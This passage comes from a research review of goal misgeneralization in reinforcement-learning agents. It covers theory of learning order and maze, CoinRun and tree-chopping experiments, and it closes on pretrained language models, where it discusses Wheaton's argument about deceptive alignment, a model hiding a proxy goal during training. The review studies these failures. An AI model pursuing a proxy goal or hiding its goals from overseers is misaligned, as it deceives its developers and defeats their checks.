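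The proofs cover isolated choices and small environments where a table can list every state. A neural network shares weights between situations, so learning to search in one maze may help it search in another. Mei and Osband also propose a fix, which scales each update by how much better than average the action was and how surprising it was. Under this rule, every action that beats the dominant one helps the policy escape, or at least doesn't hinder it. When a neural network had to classify handwritten digits from reward alone, their method recovered from bad starts faster than the standard one.

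*Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) studies agents that use shared weights to learn several things and whose current behaviour determines the data they learn from next. This combination can make an agent pass through plateaus, learning one thing at a time even where learning several in parallel would be better. The paper relates these plateaus to saddle points, like those behind saddle-to-saddle learning. So learning from reward can also proceed in stages, but which stage comes first depends partly on the agent's behaviour.

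### Sparse rewards and what solvable models track

In the examples so far, a reward follows each choice, but often it arrives only after a long series of right choices. Patel, Lee and colleagues (2023) analysed a model of this situation in *The RL Perceptron*. A one-layer network, the student, makes T yes-or-no choices, each about a new random input. A fixed network, the teacher, defines the right choices, but the student never sees them. In the basic version, the student gets a reward at the end if every choice was right and nothing otherwise.

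When the inputs are very high-dimensional, the size of the student's weights and their overlap with the teacher's weights describe the whole course of learning. The overlap grows at a rate proportional to P^(T−1), where P is the probability of getting a single choice right and T is the number of choices the student must get right. An untrained student guesses, so P is ½ and each additional choice halves the initial speed. A student that must get 13 choices right starts at 1/4,096 the speed of one that must get a single choice right. Its reward stays flat for a long time and then jumps. The same one-layer network has no such plateau when it learns from labels, so in this model the plateau comes from the reward.

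Langosco and colleagues suggest that proxies may be easier to learn because the agent meets them more often, and this result makes their suggestion more precise. In the model, learning starts 1,024 times as fast on a task that takes 2 correct choices as on one that takes 12, even though the inputs are equally easy to use. But the shorter task has this advantage only if reward follows it, so a proxy that the agent meets often is not learned faster for that reason if reward rarely follows it.

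Designers can shorten the plateau by rewarding partial success, but final performance can be worse. When Patel and colleagues rewarded students for getting only some of 13 choices right, the students learned faster but ended up less accurate. The update reinforces every choice in a rewarded attempt, including the wrong ones. A similar trade-off appeared in a modified version of the video game Bossfight, where the agent had to dodge projectiles until time ran out. Agents with four lives improved sooner than agents with one life but ended up worse, and they put less weight on dodging. Penalties for failure also sped up early learning in the model, but if the penalty was too large, learning usually settled at a second, worse stable point.

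Models like this track how quickly a policy approaches one right answer, which leaves out most of what step 3 needs. The RL perceptron has a single teacher, so no proxy competes with the intended rule. Its input features all vary equally, so none is more available than another, and the student's choices don't affect what it sees next. Two more recent models come closer. In *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima* (2026), the average update moves the weights towards their best values at speeds set by how much the features vary. If the features are uncorrelated, the ones that vary most are learned first, as in a one-layer linear network trained on labels. In *Solvable models of learning to pursue a moving target* (2026), an agent learns what to do at each moment to follow a target, and the eigenvalues of a matrix set when it learns each feature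 of its path. These features are patterns over time in what the agent does, while the features in the supervised results are functions of the input. In both models the policy moves towards one right answer, so they cannot show whether a proxy would be learned before the intended goal.

### Agents that also predict reward

Many reinforcement learning agents also learn a value function, which predicts how much reward will follow from each state. Later rewards usually count for less, because each is multiplied by a discount factor γ for every step of delay. Temporal-difference learning, a common way to learn these predictions, moves each one towards the immediate reward plus γ times the prediction for the next state.

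This method corrects some errors much faster than others. If γ is 0.99 and every prediction is too low by 1, each prediction is only 0.01 below its target, because the target includes the next prediction, which is also too low. If the errors instead alternate between +1 and −1 from one state to the next, each prediction is 1.99 away from its target. The method therefore corrects the alternating error 199 times as fast, although the uniform error is simpler.

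*Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) describes the same pattern more generally. Temporal-difference learning fits the sharply varying parts of the value function faster than smooth parts such as its overall level. Neural networks have the opposite bias, because they tend to give similar predictions for similar observations. *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) examines this conflict. Monte Carlo methods, which fit predictions to actual outcomes, give equal weight to errors in the sharp and smooth parts.

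The spectral bias of neural networks may therefore not carry over unchanged to agents that rely on a value function. Theorists have solved parts of the problem separately. *Loss Dynamics of Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning* (2023) derives the learning curve of temporal-difference learning for a fixed policy, and Patel and colleagues study policy learning without a value function. They say a theory combining the two is still elusive.

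### Early experience that spoils later learning

Reinforcement learning agents often store their experience and train on it repeatedly, so they can overfit to their earliest experiences. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) call this tendency the primacy bias when it damages the rest of learning.

They demonstrated it with an extreme case. An agent learning to make a simulated four-legged robot run collected 100 data points and then updated its networks on them 100,000 times. It then trained normally, with one update per step, but still hadn't recovered almost a million steps later.

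They also trained an agent with nine updates per step, and it performed poorly. When they gave its stored experience to an untrained copy, the copy learned quickly and approached the best possible performance. The first agent had therefore collected good enough experience but could no longer learn from it.

They periodically reset the last layers of the network, or the whole of a small network, while keeping the stored experience. Across 26 Atari games, the resets raised one agent's average normalised score from 0.38 to 0.48, excluding the best and worst quarters of the runs. Resets made little difference on tasks the agent already handled well. Two standard forms of regularisation, dropout and a penalty on large weights, did not overcome the bias.

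The agent's early learning did lasting harm, but this is weaker evidence for step 5 than it first appears, because the agent kept no goal. The primed agent couldn't run at all, whereas goal misgeneralization requires an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal. An agent that mastered a proxy before losing the ability to learn would keep the proxy, but these experiments do not produce that sequence.

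Researchers have also become less sure that overfitting is the cause. The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that recent work has moved towards more measurable explanations, such as units that stop responding, weights that grow too large and internal features that collapse into fewer independent directions. *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios* (2024), which repeated the priming experiment on a simpler task, focuses on value divergence, in which predictions of future reward end up far from the true values. On these accounts, the network has lost some of its general capacity to learn, rather than come to prefer what it learned first.

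### Regret against complexity

The most direct theoretical support for the idea that training on reward produces simple policies first comes from Elliott and colleagues. They start from an idealised learner that assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights and updates these probabilities with experience, rather than adjusting one network step by step. After n attempts at the task, a setting's probability is proportional to its starting probability times e^(−nG), where G is the regret estimated from those attempts. Settings with low regret therefore become more probable relative to the others as n grows.

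Many settings of the weights produce nearly the same behaviour, and the probability of that behaviour depends on how many there are. The local learning coefficient, λ, measures this around a given solution: the volume of nearby settings whose regret is within 1/n of the solution's own shrinks roughly as n^(−λ) as n grows. Suppose regret depends on a single weight w. If the regret is w², then with n = 10,000 the weight has to be within 0.01 of its best value, and λ is ½. If the regret is w⁴, being within 0.1 is enough, and λ is ¼. A smaller λ therefore means that the weights can change more without raising regret much, and Elliott and colleagues treat a solution with a small λ as simple.

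The negative logarithm of the probability that the learner gives to the region around a solution is called its free energy. Elliott and colleagues proved that, up to smaller terms,

F = nG + λ log n

The learner favours the solution with the lowest F. The regret term grows in proportion to n, while the complexity term grows only with its logarithm. A simple policy with high regret can therefore win at first and lose later. If δG is the amount by which the simple policy's regret exceeds the complex one's, and δλ is the difference in complexity, the two policies draw level at n*, where

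n*/log n* = δλ/δG

The estimates of λ for two successive policies in a cheese maze differ by 97.75. If we assume a regret gap of 0.05 for illustration, the ratio of the λ difference to the regret gap is 1,955, and n* is about 19,300 attempts. The simpler policy's free energy is lower by about 400 at 10,000 attempts, but higher by about 960 at 40,000. Since probability falls exponentially with free energy, the learner switches almost completely from the simpler policy to the more complex one within a small range of n.

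If no level distinguishes two policies, δG is zero and the learner never switches from the simpler one. If distinguishing levels are rare, δG is small and the switch comes later. Halving the gap to 0.025 moves n* to about 41,600.

The formula also predicts when an intermediate policy will never be the favourite. If three policies increase in complexity, the middle one is the favourite at some n only if its share of the total reduction in regret is larger than its share of the total increase in complexity. With the estimates from the maze, the middle policy accounts for 97.75 of the 300.27 increase in complexity, so it would need to achieve about a third of the reduction in regret. Otherwise the learner goes straight from the simplest policy to the best.

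The theory supports the order claim more than the persistence claim. The idealised learner's preferences after n attempts depend on all the data so far, and an earlier preference for a policy gives that policy no advantage. A simple proxy that survives to the end does so because it is simple and nearly as good. In the first section's terms, this learner has low path dependence.

### A mouse in an empty room

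Elliott and colleagues tested their predictions in an 11×11 room with no inner walls, a simplified version of the cheese maze of Abdel Sadek and colleagues. The mouse earns a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, discounted by γ for each step. The cheese is in a random cell with probability α and in the top-left corner otherwise. The policy is an image network with 15 convolutional layers, trained with a plain policy gradient. Elliott and colleagues frame their question in terms of stochastic gradient descent, but they used the Adam optimiser.

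The main runs used α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98 because these settings produced the full sequence of stages most often. In 23 of 25 runs, the mouse went through three distinct policies, with long plateaus between fairly sudden changes.

| Stage | What the mouse does | What it uses from its observation | Estimated λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up or left | Moves up or left with equal probability in every state | Nothing | 28.4 |
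| Towards the corner | Takes a direct route to the corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | Walls, and the cheese if it lies up or left | 126.2 |
| To the cheese | Takes a direct route to the cheese | The positions of the mouse and the cheese | 328.7 |

To estimate λ, they let the weights of a saved copy of the network drift at random while pulling them back towards their saved values and towards lower regret. The estimate is 1,000 times the average rise in regret during the drift. Regret rose by an average of 0.028 for the up-or-left policy (an estimate of 28.4) and 0.33 for the cheese-seeking policy (328.7), so the weights behind the cheese-seeking policy are much more sensitive to disturbance.

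The estimates rose sharply at each change of policy while regret fell, as the theory predicts. The total size of the weights grew steadily, so it would not have revealed the stages. A statistical test also ruled out that λ was just regret on another scale.

Elliott and colleagues also re-estimated λ using only rooms with the cheese in the corner, where the corner-seeking and cheese-seeking policies both earn full reward. These estimates were much noisier, but they often spiked or changed direction when the mouse switched from one policy to the other. Researchers might therefore sometimes be able to detect a change of goal from the shape of the regret landscape, even in rooms where behaviour doesn't reveal it.

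The first stage is a problem for the argument from learning order. Steps 1 and 2 concern features of the input, but the up-or-left policy ignores its input. The mouse therefore first learns a fixed habit rather than an available feature such as the corner or the cheese. We could make the steps fit by counting "always 1" as a feature, but the agent couldn't use that feature to detect and pursue anything.

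The second stage fits the order claim better, since the mouse heads for the corner before it learns to go to the cheese in every room. But the mouse already responds to the cheese when the cheese is on its way to the corner, so the network doesn't learn about the cheese only after the corner. It first uses the cheese's position to make detours on the route to the corner, and later as the destination.

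This corner-seeking mouse also performs poorly enough that a developer could see it was unfinished, unlike the agent in the first section, which earns 0.99. Moving only up and left, the mouse can reach the cheese in about 29% of the rooms where the cheese is placed at random. That brings its total to about 58% of all training rooms when α is 0.6.

### Changing the mix of rooms and the discount

Whether the corner stage appears depends on the training conditions. Elliott and colleagues tried four values of α from 0.4 to 0.7 and three values of γ from 0.97 to 0.99, with 14 or 15 runs for each combination. When γ was 0.99 and α was 0.6 or 0.7, the mouse skipped the corner stage in every run and went straight from "up or left" to the cheese. When γ was 0.98 and α was 0.7, it skipped the stage in some runs.

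The free-energy formula offers a rough explanation. A higher γ reduces the penalty for delay. A path that is five steps too long loses about 14% of the reward when γ is 0.97 and only 5% when γ is 0.99, so the direct route to the corner improves less on wandering up and left. With a higher α, more of the available improvement comes from rooms where the cheese is elsewhere. Both changes reduce the corner policy's share of the total improvement, and the formula predicts that the learner will skip that policy if its share is small enough. The values of λ could also change with α and γ, so the threshold of one third is only approximate.

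If α is 1, nothing favours the corner, so there is no reason to expect the mouse to pass through these stages. If α is 0, the cheese is always in the corner during training, and the mouse keeps heading there even when the cheese is later placed elsewhere, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues found in their original maze study. When α is between 0.4 and 0.7, distinguishing levels are very common and the corner stage is temporary. The experiments do not cover the range that matters most for step 5, where α is a few percent or less.

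The theory for simplified networks discussed earlier suggests that Adam loses the simplicity bias of gradient descent, yet these Adam-trained agents learned in stages from simple to complex. Training on reward may produce stages that training on labels would not, for example because of the factor of p. Or the theory may not describe a 15-layer network well.

### How far the theory reaches

The proofs need two conditions. One is that no single attempt can earn more than the best achievable average from the same starting position. This holds in the room, where every move has a fixed result, but fails in environments with random outcomes, where a poor policy can occasionally earn more than a good one does on average. Elliott and colleagues say that going much beyond this condition will require new techniques.

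The other condition limits how much the estimated regret can vary near a solution. At the best policies, it follows from the condition on returns, but researchers have to check it separately at solutions that are only locally best. A corner-seeking policy in a room with moving cheese is at most locally best, so the crossover formula is least secure for the kind of policy the argument is about.

The link from the idealised learner to ordinary training is also unproven, and the timing shows how loose it is. Elliott and colleagues fitted a simple formula to the number of updates the mouse needed to move from "up or left" to the corner stage:

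−180.2 + 687.9α + 15.1/(1 − γ)

The formula was never off by more than 9.1%. For the main runs it gives about 990 updates of 9,600 rooms each, so the change came after about 9.5 million attempts. The illustrative calculation above put it at 19,300 attempts, about 500 times sooner. That calculation assumed the regret gap, but the gap would have to be hundreds of times smaller to close the difference. The theory predicts the order of the stages much better than their timing.

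All this evidence comes from one small room, where a fixed habit is enough to reach the proxy. If the proxy moved around, like the red object discussed earlier, the goal the mouse learned first would depend on both the strength of the features and how often the untrained mouse happened to reach each object.

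## Experiments on which goals agents learn, and in what order

Most experiments on goal misgeneralization test an agent only once, after training. This shows which goal the agent ended up with, but not when it learned that goal. To establish the order in which agents learn goals, researchers have to test them at several points during training.

### The first demonstrations

Langosco and colleagues were the first to demonstrate goal misgeneralization experimentally in deep reinforcement learning. Most of their agents played modified games from Procgen, a benchmark of simple video games in which a program generates the levels.

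In CoinRun, their agent failed to go for the coin much less often when they put the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with a different training method in *Goal Misgeneralization*. (They are a different group from the Shah and colleagues who paired digits with photographs.) Their agents trained with the coin somewhere in the last fifth of each level, and learned to find coins anywhere in a level.

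Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to find out whether their original agent had learned "move right" or "move to the wall at the end". The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, which favours "move right".

The agent was trained with PPO, a policy gradient method that trains an actor to choose actions and a critic to predict future reward. The two learned different proxies. The critic predicted the most reward just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference to its predictions. In an agent like this, the actor and the critic could differ in which goal they learn first.

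An agent can follow the "move right" proxy using almost no information from the screen. The same is true of the up-or-left habit that agents learned first in the cheese maze of Elliott and colleagues. The CoinRun agent may also have started by learning to move right, but the published tests cover only agents that had finished training, so they don't show whether it did.

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a maze game in which the cheese was always in the upper right corner. They then trained other agents with the cheese placed anywhere within a region around that corner, making the region larger for each agent. Agents trained with larger regions were better at finding cheese elsewhere, but they still used location as a proxy unless the region was quite large.

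A third game rewards the agent for opening chests, each of which uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. The rules of the game suggest that the agent learns to value keys first, because it gets no reward from a chest, and so can't learn anything from one, until it has picked up a key. This is a concrete case of the dependency argument from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, but the finished agent's behaviour doesn't show whether it came to value keys before chests.

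Shah and colleagues found a similar result in a grid where apples earn a point, monsters take one away, and shields destroy monsters. An agent trained on rounds of 25 steps almost always had monsters around it during training. When tested in rounds of 200 steps, it often destroyed them all early and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Its goal seemed to lie partway between "always prefer shields" and "prefer shields while there are monsters". An agent trained on rounds of 100 steps, which included periods without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on rounds of 200. Proxy goals can therefore be matters of degree, and one may replace another gradually.

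### How rare distinguishing levels can be

Langosco and colleagues did not test any share of random coins between 0 and 2%. Abdel Sadek and colleagues covered that range by varying the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, then comparing how well the trained agents did on distinguishing levels. They used three small grid worlds: the maze with cheese in the corner, a world where the cheese was usually on a dish and the proxy was to go to the dish, and a version of the game with keys and chests.

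With ordinary training, in which the mix of levels stays fixed, agents in the corner maze and the chest game pursued the proxy unless distinguishing levels made up at least about 10% of training. In the dish maze, about 1% was enough for agents to learn the intended goal. The threshold in CoinRun was 2%, so thresholds differ by a factor of about ten even among environments that all look like toy problems.

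These agents did well on ordinary levels, and incompetence didn't explain their failure on levels that distinguished the proxy from the intended goal. In training, they sometimes met levels where the reward penalised following the proxy, but too rarely to change the result.

The researchers also tried training methods based on regret. The corner-seeking mouse in the first section had a regret of at most 0.01, because the cheese was elsewhere in only one maze in a hundred. An adversary that picks mazes to maximize the mouse's regret will pick only those with the cheese elsewhere, and the regret can rise to nearly 1. Minimax regret training is meant to find the policy with the smallest regret against such an adversary. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a policy within ε of this optimum earns within ε of the best possible reward on any mix of the available levels, so it can't fail badly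 on distinguishing levels.

Practical methods only approximate the adversary. One stores the levels where the agent's estimated regret has been highest and trains on those. A second also makes random changes to stored levels to create similar ones. Both need the best possible reward on a level, which they can compute exactly with a search algorithm or estimate from the agent's best result there so far.

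In the corner maze, every version prevented the failure when 1% of the underlying levels were distinguishing, a share at which ordinary training failed. The second method with exact regret worked in all three environments, at every share above zero that the researchers tested. But with estimated regret, it did worse than ordinary training in the chest game, where high rewards are hard to reach by chance on the distinguishing levels. An agent that has never done well on a level has no record of the higher reward it could get, so its estimated regret there is too low and the method passes over the level.

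This is good evidence that the proxy's survival depends on how much of training penalises it, but weaker evidence about the order in which agents learn goals. Regret-based training might remove a proxy that the agent has already learned, or it might supply so many distinguishing levels early on that the agent never learns the proxy. The researchers measured how often the adversary chose distinguishing levels over the whole of training and how well the finished agents did, and neither measurement distinguishes between the two possibilities. Their closest test of displacement was to train agents in the dish maze for much longer. This made ordinary training slightly more robust, so some of the proxies that survive shorter runs may disappear with more updates.

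### Colour against shape

In the experiments so far, the proxy was a position or a step towards the goal. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line and then put it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, apparently because it had learned to seek yellow objects rather than lines.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a flaw in the original test. The game shrinks each picture from 512×512 pixels to 64×64 before the agent receives it. In a sample of 100 levels, this erased the line about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. The agent may have ignored many red lines because they were not in its input.

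The researchers built a simpler maze in which both objects were always visible, and trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which determined the network's starting weights and the training mazes. Each trained agent played 1,000 new mazes containing two objects, and the researchers recorded which object it reached first and how many steps it took. A trained agent needed about 4 steps and a randomly moving one about 96, so they could tell a change of preference from a loss of skill.

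Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiment. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line.

The explanation is that the network receives the picture as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue light. Pure yellow is full red plus full green, so an agent can find a yellow line from either the red grid or the green grid. In the green grid, a green line looks the same as the yellow line from training, while a red line is dark. An agent that relies on the green grid would therefore choose a green line over a yellow gem, which looks like a preference for shape, but a yellow gem over a red line, which looks like a preference for colour.

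To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on plain black backgrounds. When choosing between a red line and a green line, these agents split about evenly, and many had no strong preference. Agents' choices in this test accounted for 56% of the variation in their preferences between the yellow gem and the red line. So the choice of grid explains much, but not all, of the apparent preference for colour. One agent preferred the green line to the red line, and the red line to the yellow gem, as if it had learned something about both shape and colour.

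Other results fit less well. Agents trained to reach a red line on a black background had only one grid to use, so the researchers expected them all to behave alike. When these agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, they split about evenly, and the researchers could not explain why. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and remained highly capable.

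These results make step 4 harder to apply. The researchers asked about colour and shape, but part of the answer turned out to be about red and green grids. To predict which proxy is more available, we need to know what counts as a feature for the network, and the names people give to objects can mislead us about that.

They also show that agents with the same architecture, reward and training method can end up with different goals. The seed changed both the weights and the mazes, so we can't tell which mattered. If the red and green grids are about equally useful, the theory of learning order doesn't predict which one an agent will learn first, and small differences at the start of training could decide which one it comes to rely on. The theory's predictions should be more reliable when one feature is much stronger than the others. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested only finished agents, so we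 can't tell whether an agent that relies on green learned green first, or learned both and later came to depend on it.

### An agent that chopped down every tree

In one experiment, Shah and colleagues followed an agent through training. The agent moved around a 10×10 grid that started with ten trees, and earned a point for each tree it chopped. Trees grew back faster when more were standing. A new tree appeared on about 29% of steps when nine were standing, 17% when three were, and 9% when one was. When none were left, the chance was one in a million. The best policy is therefore to leave most of the trees standing and chop at the rate they grow back.

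The grid never reset, so the effects of the agent's earlier actions persisted. Shah and colleagues measured the policy's affinity for trees at different points in training, separately for each number of trees from one to ten. This score is about 0 for a policy that moves at random and about 1 for one that chops as fast as it can.

| Point in training | What the agent did | Trees usually standing |
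|---|---|---|
| Start | Moved at random and rarely chopped | 10 |
| After the first rise in reward | Chopped even when only one to three trees remained | None, in most copies of the grid |
| After a long period of almost no reward | Stopped chopping when one to three trees remained | Recovering |
| End | Chopped freely at seven or more trees and hardly at all below that | 6 to 9 |

The agent trained on 256 copies of the grid at once, all using the same policy, so the copies are not independent repetitions. The published graphs show one randomly chosen run, and the researchers report the same pattern in runs with other seeds.

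The order claim predicts this sequence, in which "chop trees as fast as possible" came before "chop trees sustainably". The sequence also counts against the persistence claim, because the agent eventually gave up the first goal. But simplicity may not be why the agent learned that goal first. At the start, the agent was so clumsy that there were always plenty of trees, so both goals called for getting better at chopping. The goals required different behaviour only once the agent was good enough to use up the trees. Even an agent with no bias towards simple goals could have gone through this sequence, since early training gave it no reason to hold back.

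We might also doubt that the agent's goal changed. An agent that always wanted as many trees as possible in the long run, but hadn't yet learned how slowly a bare grid recovers, would also have chopped too many. Shah and colleagues count a goal as consistent with an agent's behaviour if the behaviour performs well on that task, whether or not the agent represents the goal internally. By that definition, the goal did change. But if a goal is an objective inside a planner, the same graphs could show a fixed goal and an improving model of the world.

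The experiment also showed one way a proxy can persist. In other runs, the researchers made it impossible for new trees to appear on a bare grid. The agent again chopped down every tree, but this time it never recovered, because acting on its early goal had removed the situations that would have corrected that goal. An agent whose world resets after every attempt would not get stuck in this way. In the self-trapping described earlier, by contrast, the better action is still available but the agent rarely tries it.

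### Brown and Young's two-stage training

In the two-stage experiments, Brown and Young chose the order of the goals themselves. Their target objects combined three colours (black, red and blue) with four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring). Twelve agents learned to reach one object each, over 3 million steps. The researchers then copied each agent and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on one of the eight red or black objects. This produced 96 two-stage agents, or 108 agents including the original twelve.

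The tests added green and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 mazes with every pair. The object scores described earlier correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.7% of held-out pairs, excluding pairs where the agent was nearly indifferent.

Brown and Young averaged these scores over all objects with a given colour or shape to see how much an agent valued each feature. On average, shape influenced the agents' choices more than colour. Crosses had the strongest influence, and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. The pattern had exceptions. An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red things, but one trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red things and cared only weakly about diamonds.

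This seems to contradict the preference for yellow gems in the earlier mazes. Brown and Young attribute their result to the known tendency of convolutional networks, the usual kind of image network, to classify objects by shape. But Ramanauskas and Şimşek also used convolutional networks, so this tendency can't account for both results. The objects also differed, since yellow and red share a colour grid, while Brown and Young's red, green and blue each had their own. It seems safer to treat a feature's strength as specific to a particular network and set of images than to look for a general rule about colour and shape.

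Values learned in the first stage persisted in individual agents. For example, an agent trained on blue diamonds and then red crosses still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, as well as crosses.

They also show how a feature shared by successive targets hinders learning a new one. An agent trained on red diamonds and then red crosses valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses did. One likely reason is that an agent that already goes to red things will reach red crosses from the start of the second stage, so learning "cross" would add little reward. Brown and Young note that some agents' training curves didn't dip when the target changed, because the new target had a feature the agents already pursued. They compare the effect to gradient starvation.

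### Training as repeated projection

Brown and Young used a model called latent policy gradients to predict preferences from training history. It represents the agent by ten hidden numbers, one for each colour and shape in the tests. A table of weights, the saliency matrix S, converts these numbers into values for features. An object's value v is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. When the object is the only one in the maze, the model predicts that the agent will reach it with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−v)).

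Simulated training raises p by gradient ascent. The objective also includes a bonus, of strength τ, for keeping behaviour somewhat unpredictable. The size of the push on the hidden numbers is then proportional to

(1 − τv) p(1 − p)

The factor p(1 − p) also appeared in the earlier example with a single choice. The factor (1 − τv) reaches zero when v equals 1/τ, so each stage of training ends once its target object's value is 1/τ.

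Many settings of the hidden numbers give the target a value of exactly 1/τ, and together they form a flat surface, like a plane in three dimensions. The push always points straight at this surface, so training moves the hidden numbers to the nearest point on it, called their projection. The second stage starts from that point and projects it onto the surface for the second target. The model therefore predicts that early values persist because each stage changes the agent no more than its own target requires.

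For example, suppose every shape has a weight of 2, every colour has a weight of 1, and features do not interact. All values start at 0, and the target value is 5. The weight scales both how far an update moves the hidden number and how much that movement changes the feature's value. Each update therefore raises the shape's value four times as much as the colour's.

In the first stage, the agent trains on red crosses, which it initially values at 0 and must learn to value at 5. Training assigns 4 of that value to the cross shape and 1 to the color red.

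In the second stage, it trains on red diamonds. These are already worth 1 because they are red, so they need 4 more. Diamond gets 3.2 of that and red gets 0.8, which brings red to 1.8. Cross stays at 4 because none of the updates involve it.

| Training | Cross | Diamond | Red | Red cross | Red diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red crosses only | 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Red diamonds only | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
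| Red crosses, then red diamonds | 4 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 5.8 | 5 |
| Both targets at once | 3.33 | 3.33 | 1.67 | 5 | 5 |

After both stages, the agent still prefers red crosses, although it trained on red diamonds last. The difference of 0.8 means it would choose the red cross about 69% of the time. Red is worth more than it would be after training on red diamonds alone, and diamond is worth less because red had already supplied part of the value. Brown and Young measured both effects in real agents.

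If the targets have no feature in common, such as blue crosses and then red diamonds, the first stage leaves red diamonds with a value of 0, so each target gets its full value of 5 in either order. The real agents behaved similarly. Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the targets shared no feature.

The values the researchers fitted to the data differ from these invented ones. They estimated the target value at about 1.43. Changing only the target in the illustration to 1.43 would make the agent choose the red cross about 56% of the time. The fitted strengths, which correspond to the squared weights in the illustration, were 8.9 for cross, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamond, so not every shape was stronger than every colour. The fitted weights also allowed training on one feature to change the value of others.

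### How much the order of stages matters

The full model has 57 adjustable parameters, which all 298 agents share. The 298 include 190 further agents trained with a distractor, a second object that earned nothing, in at least one stage. Brown and Young compared the model with simpler versions by measuring how far each version's predicted choices were from the agents' actual choices, so a lower number means a better fit.

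| Model | All 298 agents | Fitted to one-stage agents, tested on two-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Guesses at random | 0.368 | 0.378 |

The predictions are much worse when the model ignores the first stage, so early training clearly matters. Which stage came first makes almost no difference to the predictions. The model without order achieves 99% of the full model's improvement over guessing in the first column, and 91% in the second, where it has to predict two-stage agents without having seen any.

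The average effect of order is small partly because of the choice of targets. Of the 96 two-stage agents in the main experiment, 48 trained on two targets with nothing in common and 8 trained on the same target twice. If features don't interact, the model predicts no effect of order for these 56 agents. The other 40 had targets that shared exactly one feature. Averaging over all the agents and all 276 pairs of objects dilutes an effect that may be large in those 40. Brown and Young conclude that order effects are real but account for a fairly small part of the variation, and that their model may not capture them fully.

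For step 5, this means the early goal persisted, but mostly for reasons other than being early. In most of these agents, a feature's value depended on whether it had ever been in a target. The order of the stages mattered mainly when an old feature made a new one partly unnecessary. This resembles a proxy blocking the intended goal, since a proxy also earns reward on levels where the intended goal would.

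Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed. Given the results of Ramanauskas and Şimşek, it is risky to draw strong conclusions from any single agent, such as the one that went from blue diamonds to red crosses. The averages over many agents are more reliable. All the agents also had the same architecture and training algorithm.

The order of training stages is also different from the order of learning within a stage. Brown and Young chose the order in which to reward the targets. In the argument from learning order, the same reward reinforces the proxy and the intended goal at the same time, and the network has to learn the proxy first without anyone setting the order. Brown and Young tested agents after each of the two stages but not during them, so they didn't observe whether an agent trained on red crosses learned to pursue crosses before it learned to pursue red objects.

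Their model implies that, within a stage with no distractor in the maze, the stronger feature gains more value but neither feature is learned first. This doesn't support the order claim. Every update pushes the hidden numbers in the same direction, so in the illustration cross is worth four times as much as red after both the first update and the last. Elliott and colleagues, by contrast, saw their mouse pass through separate phases within a single run. The final preferences of Brown and Young's agents can't show which description fits them, because proportional growth and distinct phases could both end at the same values.

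## Pretrained language models: when the concept of the intended goal comes first

The maze agents began with random weights, so they had to learn to recognise the cheese and to pursue it in the same run. Language models first learn to predict text, which gives them concepts such as cheese, instructions and honesty before they are trained with reward. According to step 4, proxy goals are usually simpler or more available than intended ones. This is much less obvious for a pretrained model, because it may already have a concept of the intended goal when reward training starts.

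### If understanding comes before goals

David Wheaton builds an argument on this difference. He argues that a model is unlikely to develop a lasting proxy goal if it understands the training goal before it becomes goal-directed. He is concerned with deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its proxy goal during training, but his claim about the order applies to proxies in general.

Suppose developers train a pretrained model to follow instructions within ethical limits. The model already represents both ideas, and the developers can also state the goal in the prompt, but the model doesn't pursue anything very consistently yet. When a proxy and the intended goal call for different behaviour in training, updates favour whatever internal signal gets those cases right. The model already computes such a signal, so gradient descent only has to connect it to behaviour, and nothing pushes it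 to build and maintain a separate proxy. Wheaton thinks a proxy is also unlikely if understanding and goal-directedness develop together. The dangerous case is when a proxy goal forms before the model understands what its designers want.

Wheaton assumes that training on human feedback across varied tasks follows pretraining, and that this later training includes cases that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy. He limits the claim to domains with plenty of pretraining data, so a robot controller might still learn a proxy first. He puts the chance of deceptive alignment below 1%, but that figure also relies on a separate argument that long-term goals rarely arise by accident. He could therefore be right about the order of learning even if his figure is far too low.

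He also gives little weight to demonstrations of misaligned goals in toy systems, because their designers made the proxy match the intended goal perfectly during training. The later maze experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues partly answer this objection, since their agents kept the corner goal even when several percent of training mazes penalised it. But the agents had no pretraining, so they learned in the order Wheaton considers dangerous.

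### The older argument that a proxy forms early and stays

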